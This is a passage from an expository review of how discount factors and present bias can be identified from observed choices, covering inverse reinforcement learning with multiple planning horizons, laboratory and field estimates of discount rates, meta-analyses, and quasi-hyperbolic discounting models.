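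A third program, which raised the chance of being fit to 1 after exercising, would in theory identify δ. But its equation is nearly the same as the second program's, so an error of 0.01 in a measured change in log odds would move the estimate of δ by more than 1. An error of that size could easily remain after tens of thousands of recorded decisions. Cao and colleagues warn that in their own setting, too, the equations may have a unique solution but still magnify small errors.

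Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For each guess at the discount factors, finding the rewards means solving linear equations. These have a solution only if adding the observed choices does not raise their rank, which is the number of independent equations. The researchers searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01 in three simulated tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed any reward function to fit.

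With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried allowed exactly one reward function, up to a constant. About 40 percent of these reward functions performed badly in new tasks, although counting the unknowns would suggest that two experts are enough. Yao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state, so the unknowns are n − 1 rewards and two discount factors, and two experts supply more frequencies than that.

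Their results for three experts use exact choice probabilities. More combinations of rewards and discount factors fit when they use an algorithm that tolerates small mismatches. Another of their algorithms, for experts who always take the best action, estimates discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in the simplest task. These estimates rank the experts correctly by patience, but the values are wrong.

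### Testing whether people share a reward

All these results for several people fail if the people want different things. Yao and colleagues give the example of intensive care doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, and they interpret a faster approach as a lower δ. But an equally patient doctor might also act faster because they worry more about infections from the ventilator.

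Erin and Felix take the ordinary course equally often, so an analyst who assumed that they shared a reward function would wrongly conclude that they had the same δ. But in the final year, when the choice has no future consequences, Erin takes the course more often than Felix does. Discounting can't explain that difference, so their rewards must differ. Analysts who want to pool data from several people should first look for choices without future consequences.

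Any choice frequencies not needed to solve for the unknowns provide another test. Cao and colleagues note that, even in value-distinguishing settings, there may be no reward function that fits both sets of choices. In the exercise example, suppose the better program raised exercise to 55 percent in unfit months but only to 62 percent in fit months. The log odds would rise by 0.39 in unfit months and 0.08 in fit months, which no shared reward function allows. Either the rewards changed or the model of how people choose is wrong. With real data, the analyst could draw this conclusion only if the mismatch were larger than sampling error could explain.

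The rewards can differ even when the data pass this test. If the better program also made exercise more pleasant by 0.2 in every month, the log odds would still rise equally in both states. The analyst, assuming the correct δ of 0.9, would conclude that a fit month is worth 5.9 more than an unfit one, instead of 3.7. Following one person through several settings avoids differences between people, but how pleasant the action is may still change between settings.

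Other people's behavior can also provide information when their rewards differ. Hao and colleagues simulate three competing firms with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Whether a rival was active last year helps predict what it will do next, but given the rivals' current actions, it doesn't affect a firm's profit this year. Hao and colleagues also assume that profit depends on how many rivals are active, not which ones, and place some limits on entry costs and resale values. Together, these conditions allow each firm's δ to be identified from its own choices, even though the firms have different costs. The assumption about rivals would be doubtful if one were a much stronger competitor than the other.

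## Measuring discounting in experiments and field studies

The methods described so far depend on finding variation that separates δ from the rewards. An experimenter can create this variation by offering people the same kind of reward at different dates. Most experiments report the result as an annual discount rate, the extra share of a reward that a person requires for waiting a year. If a period is one year, the rate is 1/δ − 1, so a δ of 0.95 gives a rate of 5.3 percent.

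### Experimental designs and what they hold fixed

| Design | What stays the same | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner-or-later money choices | The reward is always money | People spend the money when they get it, and every extra dollar is worth the same |
| Paired risk and time tasks | The reward is always money | People spend the money when they get it, and choices about lotteries reveal how the value of extra money declines |
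| Convex time budgets | The reward is always money | People spend the money when they get it |
| Effort at different dates | The task | The task is equally unpleasant on each date |
| Stated choices with assigned prices | The product and its price today | People believe the future prices they are told and answer as they would act |

A typical list of money choices offers $100 today against a series of larger amounts in a year. Suppose Gina takes the $100 whenever the later amount is below $130 and waits whenever it is above. If every dollar is worth the same to her, the weight she puts on next year is 100/130 = 0.77, which is an annual discount rate of 30 percent.

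Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, describe several weaknesses of such lists. A list only places a person's discount rate between the rates implied by two adjacent rows, some people switch back and forth between options, and the early rows influence answers to the later ones. Some experimenters therefore ask further questions about rates between the two rows where a person switched. Many also add a front-end delay, so that the choice is between, say, one month and thirteen months from now. Both payments then take similar effort to collect, and people have similar doubts about whether the experimenter will pay them.

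The figure of 30 percent overstates Gina's impatience if extra money is worth less to her the more she gets. Andersen and coauthors (2008) dealt with this by also asking people to choose between lotteries. Suppose Gina is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If her utility is the amount raised to some power a, then 25^a = 0.5 × 100^a, so a is 0.5 and her utility is the square root of the amount. Her choice between dates then implies

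√100 = δ × √130, so δ = 10/11.40 = 0.877

Her rate is therefore 14 percent, less than half the original figure.

This method assumes that the same utility function governs choices about risk and choices about time. But people can dislike lotteries for other reasons. If Gina would accept $15 for certain instead of the lottery because she hated the thought of ending up with nothing, the same calculation would give a rate of 10 percent and make her look more patient than she is. The method also treats the payment as separate from the rest of her money. If she thought of it as added to the $2,000 she spends each month, square-root utility would make the lottery worth $49.70 to her, and the correction would lower her rate only from 30 percent to 29.5 percent.

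Andreoni and Sprenger, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, observe that earlier attempts at this correction implied an exceptionally steep decline in the value of extra money. Their design doesn't need lotteries. A person divides a budget between two dates, and any money left for the later date earns interest. Someone who values every dollar equally would put the whole budget on one date, but Gina, with her square-root utility, would divide $100 like this:

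| Interest on money left for next year | Gina takes now | Gina takes next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $56.50 | $43.50 |
| 30 percent | $50.00 | $65.00 |

If each dollar left for later grows to R dollars, the best division satisfies

log(amount now / amount later) = −(log R + log δ) / (1 − a)

From the upper row to the lower one, log R rises by 0.262 and the left side falls by 0.525, so 1/(1 − a) is 2 and a is 0.5. In the upper row, log R is zero and the left side is 0.262, so log δ is −0.131 and δ is again 0.877. We can therefore infer how the value of extra money declines for her from her response to interest, and then use her division without interest to find δ.

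Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) replaced money with tedious work. Participants decided how much of it to do on each of two dates, with an exchange rate between the dates serving as the interest rate. People can't easily borrow or save finished work, so these choices are closer to a trade-off between experiences. But the analyst must assume the work is equally unpleasant on both dates, which would be wrong for a student with an exam on one of them. These experiments usually last weeks, so they are better at detecting present bias than at measuring ordinary discounting. At an annual rate of 15 percent, a four-week delay lowers the weight on a task by only about 1 percent.

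Dubé, Hitsch and Jindal (2014) asked people whether they would buy a durable product now or later, and told them what prices to expect. Changing the assigned future price affects the value of waiting but not of buying today, which gives the experimenter an exclusion restriction. Assigning prices also means the experimenter doesn't have to guess what people expect. The weakness is that nobody actually waits. Yao, Mela and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, point out that participants made decisions about annual budgets in a single session.

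### Why money choices may reveal borrowing conditions

Even after the correction for declining value, Gina's answers about money may be weak evidence of her time preference. Suppose she has savings that earn 3 percent a year and a credit card that charges 20 percent. If an experimenter offers more than 20 percent for waiting, she should wait even if she wants to spend the money today, because she can use the card now and repay it from the larger payment. If the offer is below 3 percent, she should take the money today even if she wants to spend it next year, because her savings account pays more. Her δ matters only for offers between 3 and 20 percent. Everyone in her position who used these options fully would appear to have a discount rate in that range, however patient they were.

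Gina's answer of 30 percent therefore means that she either can't make these trades or doesn't think of them. If her card is at its limit, the answer partly measures how badly she needs cash this month. If she treats the experiment as separate from her other finances, which economists call narrow bracketing, we can learn more about δ from it. We can't tell from her answer alone which explanation is right. Cohen and colleagues also conclude that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on factors other than time preference.

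Some patterns across studies suggest that access to cash affects measured discount rates. Matousek and colleagues find higher discount rates among students in field experiments, and students are often short of money. They find lower rates when the payments are larger relative to household spending, perhaps because the trouble of borrowing or saving matters less for large sums. They conclude that current experiments may not properly identify preferences but are still useful for learning how people behave under various constraints.

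### Field estimates

Field studies often involve larger sums and decisions with real consequences. In the early 1990s, the US military encouraged people to leave and offered over 65,000 of them a choice between a lump sum and an annuity. *The Personal Discount Rate* (Warner and Pleeter, 2001) used these choices to estimate discount rates. The method starts from the break-even rate, at which the two options are worth the same. For example, a lump sum of $28,100 today and an annuity of $5,000 at the end of each year for 20 years break even at 17 percent. Someone with a discount rate of 5.7 percent would value that annuity at about $58,800 and should choose it.

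In the actual program, the break-even rates were above 17 percent, yet most people took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. Pleeter and Warner's estimates range from 0 to over 30 percent and vary with characteristics such as age and education. *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017) reports the average as 12 to 13 percent after inflation. This is surprisingly low given that most people turned down a return of more than 17 percent, and inflation of about 3 percent a year explains only part of the difference. Each choice shows only whether a person's rate is above or below the break-even rate, so the average also depends on how the analyst models the spread of rates across people.

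Many of those leaving may have wanted cash to move house or to support themselves while they looked for work. A later choice in the same military implied a much lower discount rate. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year could take either $30,000 and a less generous pension or a better pension without the cash. Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015) estimated an average rate of 5.7 percent from these decisions. Horowitz and colleagues think this rate is the better guide to retirement choices that people know about years in advance.

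The phone study by Yao and colleagues covers a much shorter period. A Chinese company offered some of its pay-per-minute customers a monthly plan with free minutes. The main sample is 284 people who chose a plan with 450 free minutes and a charge of 0.4 yuan for each extra minute. Under the old plan, a call today didn't affect the price of a call next week, so usage revealed the immediate reward of calling. Under the new plan, minutes used early in the month could lead to charges later, so the researchers could estimate δ from how carefully people saved their free minutes. They estimated a weekly δ of 0.90 (95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97).

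Yao and colleagues needed the choices without later consequences to estimate δ precisely. When they left those choices out, the standard error of δ rose to 0.52, and they could not rule out a value of either 0 or 1.

Yao and colleagues convert their weekly estimate to an annual rate of 22,640 percent. At that rate, $1,000 in a year would be worth about $4 today, which can't be how these customers plan for the next year. Even a weekly discount factor of 0.97, the patient end of the interval, implies an annual rate of about 390 percent. People who lose track of their remaining minutes would also use too many early in the month, and this would appear as impatience in the model. Present bias is another possible explanation, but the researchers found little support for it when they added it to the model.

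Yao and colleagues' estimate still matters for predictions within a month. They also fitted the model with δ fixed at 0.995 a week, a common assumption, and this version underestimated customers' sensitivity to price by 16 percent. A company that used the fixed-δ version to choose a new plan would raise its revenue by 0.27 percent, compared with 1.11 percent if it used the version with the estimated δ.

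Solar panels involve much longer delays. De Groote and Verboven (2018), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, studied households in Flanders. These households paid for their panels upfront and then received a guaranteed subsidy for the electricity the panels produced. The government cut this subsidy for new buyers several times, on dates announced in advance. Buyers in 2006 got €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years, but by the end of 2012 new buyers got only €90 for 10 years.

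The response of demand to these cuts implies a monthly discount factor δ of 0.9884, or a discount rate of 15 percent a year after inflation (standard error 3.4 percentage points). The market rate was about 3 percent. At a 15 percent discount rate, a household would pay about €0.50 today for future benefits worth €1 at market rates. De Groote and Verboven calculate that the government could have got the same number of installations for about half the cost by paying the subsidy upfront.

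Households may have distrusted the government instead of discounting the future so heavily. If they expected the subsidy to end after five years, their behavior would imply a discount rate close to the market rate. The same would be true if they almost ignored benefits after the panels had paid for themselves, as they might have done because advertisements often quote the payback period. However, if households had expected the annual fee that the government later introduced for panel owners, the estimated rate would be higher, because patient households would have hurried to buy panels to enjoy more months without the fee.

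De Groote and Verboven also estimated separate discount factors for the subsidy and for other benefits, such as lower electricity bills and tax credits. The implied annual discount rates are about 8 percent for the subsidy and 240 percent for the other benefits. The larger figure is so imprecise that they couldn't reject equal discount factors at the 5 percent level. The overall estimate comes mainly from responses to the subsidy, so it is weak evidence of how households discount savings on their bills.

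Household stocks may also help measure discounting. In *Identifying the Discount Factor of Forward Looking Consumers*, Akca and Otter (2015) consider the case where people use up older packages of a product before newer ones. A household with a larger stock then waits longer to use a package it buys today, so researchers can infer δ from its purchases without making assumptions about what it expects. Akca and Otter test the method on simulated data and report survey evidence that people do use products in this order.

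### Spread and publication bias across experiments

Matousek and colleagues collected 927 estimates of the discount rate from 56 studies. The average annual rate is 80 percent and the median is 37 percent. Before they limited the influence of extreme values, the estimates ranged from −40 to 1,370 percent.

They argue that selective publication explains much of the high average. A noisy experiment sometimes produces a negative rate, which looks wrong, and sometimes a very high one, which is harder to dismiss. If researchers discard only the negative results, the published average is too high. Suppose the true rate is 33 percent, and the estimates vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Discarding the negative ones would raise the average to about 55 percent.

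Less precise studies report higher rates, which is consistent with this explanation. Matousek and colleagues correct for this pattern and prefer an average of 33 percent. Three similar methods give 15, 25 and 28 percent, and one that uses sample sizes instead of the reported standard errors gives 63 percent. All of these methods lower the average, but the size of the correction is quite uncertain.

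The pattern could also arise without selective publication. A list that never offers a smaller later payment can't record a negative rate, and experimenters may design their questions to measure low rates more precisely than high ones. Matousek and colleagues found that the pattern remains among estimates between 25 and 75 percent, where missing negative rates can't explain it, but the differences in precision could still come from question design.

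Discount rates vary greatly with the kind of reward. Other things equal, they are about 35 percentage points higher for health than for money, and 44 points higher for other rewards, such as vacations and kisses from movie stars. They are about 15 points lower for unpleasant outcomes, which fits the earlier example of someone who has an injection early to avoid dreading it. Whether the experimenter actually gives people the rewards makes little difference.

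More surprisingly, Matousek and colleagues find no clear difference between studies that correct for the declining value of money and studies that don't. For anyone with Gina's utility and answers, the correction must lower the rate. But studies differ in many other ways, and those differences may hide the effect. Studies that report both corrected and uncorrected rates for the same participants would better show how much the correction matters.

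Present bias also depends on the kind of reward. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examines 220 estimates of β from 28 articles and finds present bias on average, with some over-reporting of it. According to Matousek and colleagues, the meta-analysis implies an average β between 0.95 and 0.97. The estimates vary mainly with the kind of reward, though this effect is weaker after correcting for selective reporting.

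In the more recent *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption. One would expect this if people can move money between dates more easily than experiences. However, small delays in payment may also hide present bias for money. *How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya that varied whether same-day payments arrived immediately after the session or at the end of the business day. Imai and colleagues find that such delays influence estimates across studies.

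### How the estimates compare with the usual assumptions

If a period is one year, the usual assumption of a δ between 0.9 and 0.99 corresponds to annual discount rates between 1 and 11 percent. The table converts the estimates to the same scale and includes the crop study described earlier.

| Evidence | Annual rate | Annual δ |
|---|---|---|
| US military pension choice | 5.7% | 0.95 |
| US military severance | 12–13% | 0.89 |
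| Flemish solar panels | 15% | 0.87 |
| Iowa crops, partial rotators | 18–47% | 0.68–0.85 |
| Experiments, corrected average | 33% | 0.75 |
| Experiments, uncorrected average | 80% | 0.56 |
| Chinese phone plans | 22,640% | 0.004 |

Only the pension choice falls within the usual range, although the severance estimate comes close. The usual range is near market interest rates, which would suit a firm that can borrow freely. The estimates outside it aren't necessarily better measures of time preference, because household estimates may include distrust, inattention or a shortage of cash. An estimate that includes these influences may work better than 0.95 in a model that only has to predict choices under the same conditions. If the model is meant to recover what people value, either number can be wrong.

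Readers also need to check how long a period is. A δ of 0.99 implies an annual discount rate of 1 percent if periods are years, 13 percent if they are months and 69 percent if they are weeks. Yao and colleagues describe a weekly δ of 0.995 as standard, but this implies an annual rate of 30 percent, or an annual δ of 0.77. An annual δ of 0.95 would require a weekly δ of 0.999.

Converting to annual rates causes a further problem when people are present-biased. Suppose someone's ordinary discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a study compares immediate rewards with delayed ones. If the analyst leaves out present bias, the estimated annual rate depends on the delay:

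| Delay | Money (β = 0.938) | Other rewards (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 126% | 3,200% |
| One year | 12% | 40% |
| Ten years | 6% | 8% |

Converting to an annual rate treats the one-time penalty for a reward not being immediate as if it recurred every period. Someone with moderate present bias and ordinary patience over years may therefore appear to have an annual discount rate of thousands of percent. But present bias probably doesn't explain most of the spread in the experimental estimates, because Matousek and colleagues find no clear relationship between the length of the delay and the estimated rate.

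### Carrying a discount factor into another domain

An analyst who can't measure δ in one domain might borrow an estimate from another, for example by using answers about money to interpret choices about exercise. Matousek and colleagues cite several studies in which a person's discount rates for money and health are only weakly related. Some economists take this as evidence that people have separate time preferences for different kinds of reward.

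The same evidence could arise even if each person had a single δ. Someone might discount all experiences at the same rate, but answer questions about money according to the interest rate on a loan. Nobody can borrow health from next year, so the same person's answers about health would follow a different rule. The two measured rates would then differ, and they would be only weakly related across people. Whether people have one δ or several, the analyst can't simply use the rate for money to interpret choices about health.

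The military estimates show that a discount rate may not carry over even between two decisions about money in the same organization. Horowitz and colleagues needed to predict how many retirees would exchange part of a new pension for a lump sum. For a lump sum calculated with a low discount rate, Horowitz and colleagues predicted that 36 percent would take it if people discounted as they did in the earlier pension choice, and 62 percent if people discounted as they did when leaving during the cuts. They preferred the pension estimate because its circumstances were more similar to those of the new choice, but neither data set could test this judgment about similarity.

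An estimate borrowed from another study may not even rank people correctly by patience. In the severance data and some laboratory experiments, people with more education have lower discount rates, but *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households* finds higher rates among people with more education or better numerical skills. An analyst who used education to predict patience would therefore rank people differently depending on the study chosen.

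Chabris and coauthors (2008) found that discount rates measured in the laboratory predict behavior outside it, which suggests that the measures capture something lasting about a person. But prediction requires only a correlation, while inferring how much someone values health requires an accurate estimate of δ. Someone with a high measured rate may be more likely to skip exercise because they are impatient or because they are short of money and time.

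Abbring and Daljord recommend estimating time preference within each application because estimates vary so much between settings and populations. When that is impossible, the most defensible substitute is an estimate from decisions by similar people about similar rewards, with similar delays and access to credit. The analyst can then try several plausible discount rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

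The effect of the choice of rate depends mainly on the delay. Suppose a person accepts a treatment whose immediate unpleasantness has a reward of −1. The table shows how large the later benefit must be to make the treatment worthwhile.

| Source of the rate | Benefit arrives in one month | Benefit arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US military pension choice (5.7%) | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Flemish solar panels (15%) | 1.01 | 4.0 |
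| Experiments, corrected average (33%) | 1.02 | 17 |
| Chinese phone plans (22,640%) | 1.57 | more than 10²³ |

Choosing among the first three rates changes the answer by about 2 percent for a benefit one month away, so an analyst could reasonably use any of them if present bias is negligible. The same choice changes the answer by a factor of ten when the benefit is ten years away. An assistant that used the experimental rate might conclude that the person places an enormous value on health at 60, when the person may just be more patient about health than the experiments suggest.

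## Detecting present bias

A single discount factor, δ, can describe how impatient someone is, but it can't explain why they would make a plan and then abandon it when nothing has changed. Adding a present-bias parameter, β, can explain this, but β is harder to estimate than δ because the two affect most choices in similar ways and behavior also depends on whether people foresee their own bias.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated planners

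In the gym example described earlier, buying a membership (−1) and exercising (−16) for a later benefit (30) looks worthwhile at first, but not once exercising is immediate. A reward t periods away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the agent values its options as follows:

| | Before buying | At the gym, membership already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy the membership but go home | −1 | 0 |
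| Never buy it | 0 | – |

Skalse and Abate define three ways of dealing with this conflict:

- A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent works out the best plan afresh at each step and wrongly expects to follow it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, which makes the membership a waste of 1, so it never buys one.

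An exponential discounter with the same rewards would buy the membership and exercise if δ were above 0.59, and otherwise stay home. So only the naive agent's behavior is incompatible with exponential discounting. The resolute agent behaves like a patient exponential discounter, and the sophisticated agent behaves like an impatient one.

Misjudging an agent's foresight also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an analyst sees an agent stay home and knows every quantity except the size of the benefit. A naive agent stays home only if the benefit is below 27, while a sophisticated agent stays home whenever it is below 32. If the benefit is actually 30 and the analyst mistakes a sophisticated agent for a naive one, they will wrongly conclude that the benefit is below 27.

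Even an unused membership is weaker evidence of present bias if circumstances vary. Suppose exercising has a reward of −12 on good days and −20 on bad ones, and the agent learns which it is only after buying. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.55 would exercise on good days and go home on bad ones. The membership is worth −1 + 0.55 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 0.24, so this agent buys it and leaves it unused half the time.

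### What two exclusion restrictions can settle

In a paper dated 2020 and released in 2025, Abbring and colleagues work out what we can learn from the choices of sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Without restrictions on rewards, every pair of β and δ fits the data, just as every δ does when there is no present bias.

Each exclusion restriction adds one equation in β and δ, so separating them takes at least two. If there are T periods and the restrictions apply to choices in periods a and b, at most (T − a)(T − b) pairs of β and δ satisfy both equations. With no end date and n states, the limit is n². If the two equations share a factor, these limits don't apply, and a curve of pairs may fit. For example, two restrictions on choices in the second-to-last period both determine only the product βδ, because only one period of consequences remains.

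In a problem with three periods, one restriction in the second period and another in the first can give a unique answer:

second-period difference in log odds = βδ × D

first-period difference in log odds = βδ × [A + βδ × B + (1 − β)δ × C]

The choice and transition probabilities determine A, B, C and D. The first equation gives βδ. In the second equation, A measures how the excluded factor changes the action's effect on the middle period. B measures the same for the last period if the person takes the reference action in the middle period, and C if they choose as they usually do. The term with C is there because a sophisticated person takes into account now that they will give the last period too little weight when the middle period comes.

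Since (1 − β)δ equals δ − βδ, and βδ is already known, the second equation gives δ as long as C isn't zero. But only this one term separates β from δ, and it is often small.

Suppose A is 1 and B and C are both 0.3. Dan, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957, has a first-period difference of 0.862. Someone with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.893 has the same βδ and a difference of 0.849. Even if the analyst knew everything else exactly, they would need about 200,000 recorded choices in each of the two states being compared to reduce the margin of error to the size of this gap. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.67 has a difference of 0.805, which is easier to distinguish from Dan's but would still require about 10,000 choices in each state.

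Abbring and colleagues find the same weakness in a simulation with three periods, six states and a million people, where β is 0.8 and δ is 0.5. They can recover both parameters from the exact choice probabilities, but their estimates from 100 random samples spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4. An exponential model fitted to the same kind of data gives δ = 0.40, so an analyst who ignored present bias would get a precise estimate of βδ rather than δ.

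The researchers also applied the method to household purchases of margarine, using rival brands' prices to get 3,400 pairs of states to compare. The released version omits the results because the surviving authors cannot access the data and nobody has cleared the estimates for publication. An earlier exponential model of the same purchases had given a weekly δ of 0.41. Present bias might explain such a low number, but so might shoppers' inattention to future prices.

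### Mammograms, welfare and bed nets

Applied researchers began estimating these models before anyone had established what they could learn from the data. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, Fang and Wang (2010) studied why about a quarter of American women aged 51 to 64 in a national survey had not had a recent mammogram. They estimated δ, β, and the β that women expect to have in the future, which is 1 for someone fully naive.

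One of their exclusions is whether a woman's mother lived past 70, which helps predict the woman's own health and survival but should not change how unpleasant a mammogram is. In the working paper, the estimates of δ and β are both about 0.72 per two-year period, and the expected β is 0.9999, which implies almost complete naivety. The model predicts that the share of women screened would rise from 76 to 78 percent if they foresaw their present bias, and to 82 percent if they had none.

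Some of Fang and Wang's other exclusions are hard to believe. They assume that a woman's health insurance, education and marital status do not affect the immediate reward of a mammogram. But even a woman who gave no weight to the future (δ = 0) would be more likely to have one if her insurance paid for it. Insurance is also much more strongly related to screening than the mother's lifespan is, so the doubtful exclusions may greatly influence the estimates.

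The reported precision of Fang and Wang's estimates of β is also doubtful. When they tested their method on simulated samples of 12,500 observations, about as many as in the real data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16. For the real data, they report standard errors of 0.07 in one version and 0.02 in another. The simulated problem differs from the real one, but the simulation results give little reason to expect such precise estimates.

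Fang and Wang's proof that the data can determine all three quantities is also flawed. They argued that this holds for almost all data sets when there are more equations than unknowns. *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that their argument instead proves that almost all conceivable data sets fit no parameter values in this case. The proof therefore has no implications for the rare data sets that the model can produce.

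One of their examples has three measurements that must each equal x + y. Three arbitrary numbers almost never agree, so almost no data set fits. When the three do agree, they reveal the sum but not x or y separately. Under Fang and Wang's definition, x and y would still count as identified. The problem with β and δ is similar, because data that reveal only their product reveal only the sum of their logarithms.

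Abbring and Daljord don't show that Fang and Wang's estimates are wrong, and they say it is an open question whether partly naive discounting can be identified. Chan (2017) used similar reasoning to study choices about welfare benefits. Abbring and colleagues think the flawed proof does not undermine Chan's results, because their own theorems suggest that Chan's model is formally identified. Even if it is, estimating β and δ separately remains difficult.

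Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, collected data for this purpose. They studied households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit and later pay to have them re-treated. Nearly half did not buy, although people in the area said that malaria was costly and that the nets worked. The researchers asked households how likely they thought malaria was with and without a treated net. Because the researchers used these beliefs as the excluded factor, they did not have to assume that households knew the true risks.

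They also allowed for a mix of time-consistent, naive and sophisticated households, and used answers to questions about time preference as imperfect signals of each household's type. The method assumes that these answers don't help predict decisions about nets among households of the same type in the same circumstances.

With three periods of choices, the method can find both β and δ for sophisticated households, but it is less informative about naive ones. A sophisticated household expects to weight the following period by βδ when it next decides, and the analyst already knows βδ. A naive household expects to use δ alone, which the analyst does not know. The analyst must therefore accept a range of values or assume that naive households have the same δ as another type.

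Mahajan and colleagues estimate that about a third of households are time-consistent, half are naive and a sixth are sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of β are 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. At β = 0.06, even a household with δ = 1 would need a delayed benefit to be about 17 times as large as an immediate one to value the two equally. Both estimates are far below the average values of β from the experiments described earlier.

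One possible reason is that households overstate how much the nets help. If differences in their real expectations were only half as large as differences in their answers, the estimate of βδ would be half its true value. Correcting for that would raise 0.06 only to 0.12 for a household with the same δ. The estimate could also be too high. People who fear malaria more may sleep better under a new net from the first night, which would make them respond more strongly to their beliefs and look more patient.

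### Why delay is weak evidence of procrastination

People who wait until the last day to pay a fine may be present-biased, or they may have put it off because tomorrow might be a better day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves that an analyst cannot distinguish the two explanations from the timing of a one-time task without knowing enough about how the unpleasantness of the task varies from day to day.

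Suppose two people must each file a form today or tomorrow, and both have δ = 1. The first has no present bias, and the unpleasantness of filing on any day is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6. The expected unpleasantness of waiting is 3, so this person files today if today's level is 1 or 2. The second person has β = 0.5, and their levels are 1, 1 and 6, again equally likely. Tomorrow's average of 2.67 counts as only 1.33 today, so this person files today if today's level is 1. Both people file on the first day two thirds of the time.

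Heidhues and Strack show that this is a general problem. They assume that the value of doing the task each day is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the analyst knows exactly how often people finish on each day. For any β and δ, the probability that someone who has not yet done the task will do it that day never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any β and δ can produce any such pattern under some distribution of task values, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

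In practice, researchers assume a particular distribution, and that choice can determine the result. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with β = δ = 1 has five days to do a task whose value follows a uniform distribution. The analyst knows δ and the distribution's mean and standard deviation, but not its shape.

| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β, assuming naivety | Estimated β, assuming sophistication |
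|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The analyst knows the exact frequencies, so these errors are not due to sampling. The normal distribution also fits these frequencies so closely that the mistake would be hard to detect in real data. An analyst who chose the best-fitting of the four wrong shapes would conclude that this time-consistent person is naive and present-biased.

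The models of repeated choice described above also typically fix the shape of the taste shocks' distribution. Exclusion restrictions give those models information that task timing doesn't provide, so Heidhues and Strack's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem is still a good reason to check whether an estimate of β changes under another distribution.

Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the remaining days run out if people wait because a better day may come, and more slowly if they wait because of present bias. In the example above, five days of answers are too few to estimate β usefully, but twenty are enough to estimate it closely if the analyst knows δ.

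### Preference reversals

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals instead, because reversals distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. In Richard Thaler's example, many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. If the second apple is worth as much as the first, the first choice implies that βδ is below one half and the second implies that δ is above one half, so β must be below 1. The effort experiments described earlier rely on the same kind of comparison.

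Someone who is hungry today could make the same choices without any present bias, because an apple would be worth more to them now than on an ordinary day next year. Asking the same people again when the later date arrives shows whether they change their minds, but people also change their minds because they learn something new.

Suppose exercising is worth 0.2 more than skipping, on average, to a time-consistent person. If she decides a month ahead, before she knows the weather or her mood, she always chooses to exercise. On the day, with the usual taste shocks, she skips 45 percent of the time. All her reversals are therefore toward skipping, even though her β is 1.

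Dan also plans to exercise, and does so 45 percent of the time. From a month ahead, exercising is worth 0.57 more to him than skipping. A time-consistent person with the same preference would exercise 64 percent of the time, so the gap is due to present bias. To measure it, an analyst has to know how strongly Dan prefers to exercise when he plans ahead, but his plan shows only which option he prefers.

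### Willingness to pay for commitment

People who pay to remove their own future options seem to show both how strongly they hold a preference and that they expect to act against it. A time-consistent person has no reason to do this. Abbring and colleagues consider such behavior a promising source of evidence, but they knew of no study that had formally used it to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

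People who know they are present-biased can still have little demand for commitment, because flexibility is valuable. Suppose Dan is sophisticated and can commit a month ahead to exercising. Commitment is worth 0.57 more to him than always skipping. If he doesn't commit, he will exercise 45 percent of the time, which contributes 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.26. He can also respond to the weather and his mood, which is worth another 0.69. Flexibility is therefore worth about 0.94 in total, so Dan would refuse the commitment even if it were free. With the same discounting, he would accept it only if being fit had a reward above about 8.4, instead of 5.37.

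Deadlines can have the same problem. In Heidhues and Strack's setting, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day is another chance for the task to be easy. Their result depends on the days being alike and independent. If people know that some days will be worse than others, an earlier deadline can help them.

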